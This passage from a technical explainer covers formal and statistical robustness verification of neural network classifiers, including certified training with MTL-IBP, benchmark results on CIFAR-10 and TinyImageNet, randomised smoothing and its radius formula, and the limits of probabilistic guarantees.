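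The method approximates the network using its derivatives and widens the resulting bounds by a safety factor. In the paper's experiments, random samples and gradient attacks contradicted some certificates when the factor was 1.5. With a factor of 2, they found no contradictions in 450 tests, but the success rate at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

These certificates are not proofs like those from the other verifiers, because experiments cannot show that a factor of 2 is always enough. The radius is also probably far too small to reach another word's vector, so the certificates do not cover even one changed token.

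Current large models are much bigger. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has one trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. This reduces an upper bound on the error over the whole region around each training image, rather than just the error on the image itself as in ordinary training. Developers usually calculate the bound with interval arithmetic because it is fast. Training the network to keep this bound low tends to make more ReLUs stable.

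Relying on interval bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy. A newer method, MTL-IBP, combines the interval bound with the error on adversarial examples that an attack finds. Kaulen used it to train the six classifiers for his 2026 benchmark. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proves safe within the time limit.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
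|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered images. The networks for a radius of 2/255 are about ten percentage points less accurate, and those for 8/255 are almost 40 points less accurate. Few developers would accept a classifier that is wrong on more than 40% of unaltered images to get a guarantee on about 35%.

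Timeouts were less frequent at the larger radius, although a wider region normally makes verification harder. This is probably because training for 8/255 puts more weight on the interval bound and so leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. The networks trained for 8/255 are easier to verify partly because they are less accurate.

Timeouts also make networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the standard network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one. But if every image that timed out were safe, the true figures would be about 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network might be more robust. Kaulen therefore considers verification a growing bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

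### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network's internal structure. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

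Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning class to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same class to every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here, Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.58.

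The formula comes from the worst possible network. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. For a given p, the winning class loses its share fastest if a flat boundary separates it from the other classes and the image moves straight towards that boundary. At a distance of R, the image lies on the boundary and half the copies fall on each side. With any other boundary, the winning class keeps at least half the copies up to this distance.

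Nobody can run every possible noisy copy, so the method estimates p from a sample and calculates a lower limit on it at a chosen confidence level. If the network assigns all 10,000 copies to the same class, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.8σ. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

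Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works on large networks of any architecture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. This radius allows a large change to a few pixels, but if all 150,528 input values change equally, each can change by only about a third of a grey level.

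The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys ResNet-50 without the noise and the vote cannot use the certificate. The smoothed classifier must run the network many times for each image, which may be too slow for a car or an aircraft. An unlucky sample can also produce a false certificate, but at 99.9% confidence the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,000 for each image.

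Other statistical methods leave the classifier unchanged. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifiers NNV and n2v can use conformal prediction. This method runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates a range that should contain the output for another random input with a chosen probability. NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's totals do not separate probabilistic answers from NNV's proofs.

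These guarantees concern random inputs, so they do not rule out a deliberate attack. Suppose someone tests 10,000 random points in the region around an MNIST image and finds no adversarial examples. They can be 99.9% confident that adversarial examples fill less than 0.07% of the region. But a box spanning 99% of the permitted range of each of the 784 pixels fills only about 0.04% of the region (0.99^784 ≈ 0.0004). Every point in that box could be an adversarial example without contradicting the test, and a gradient attack might find one in a few steps.
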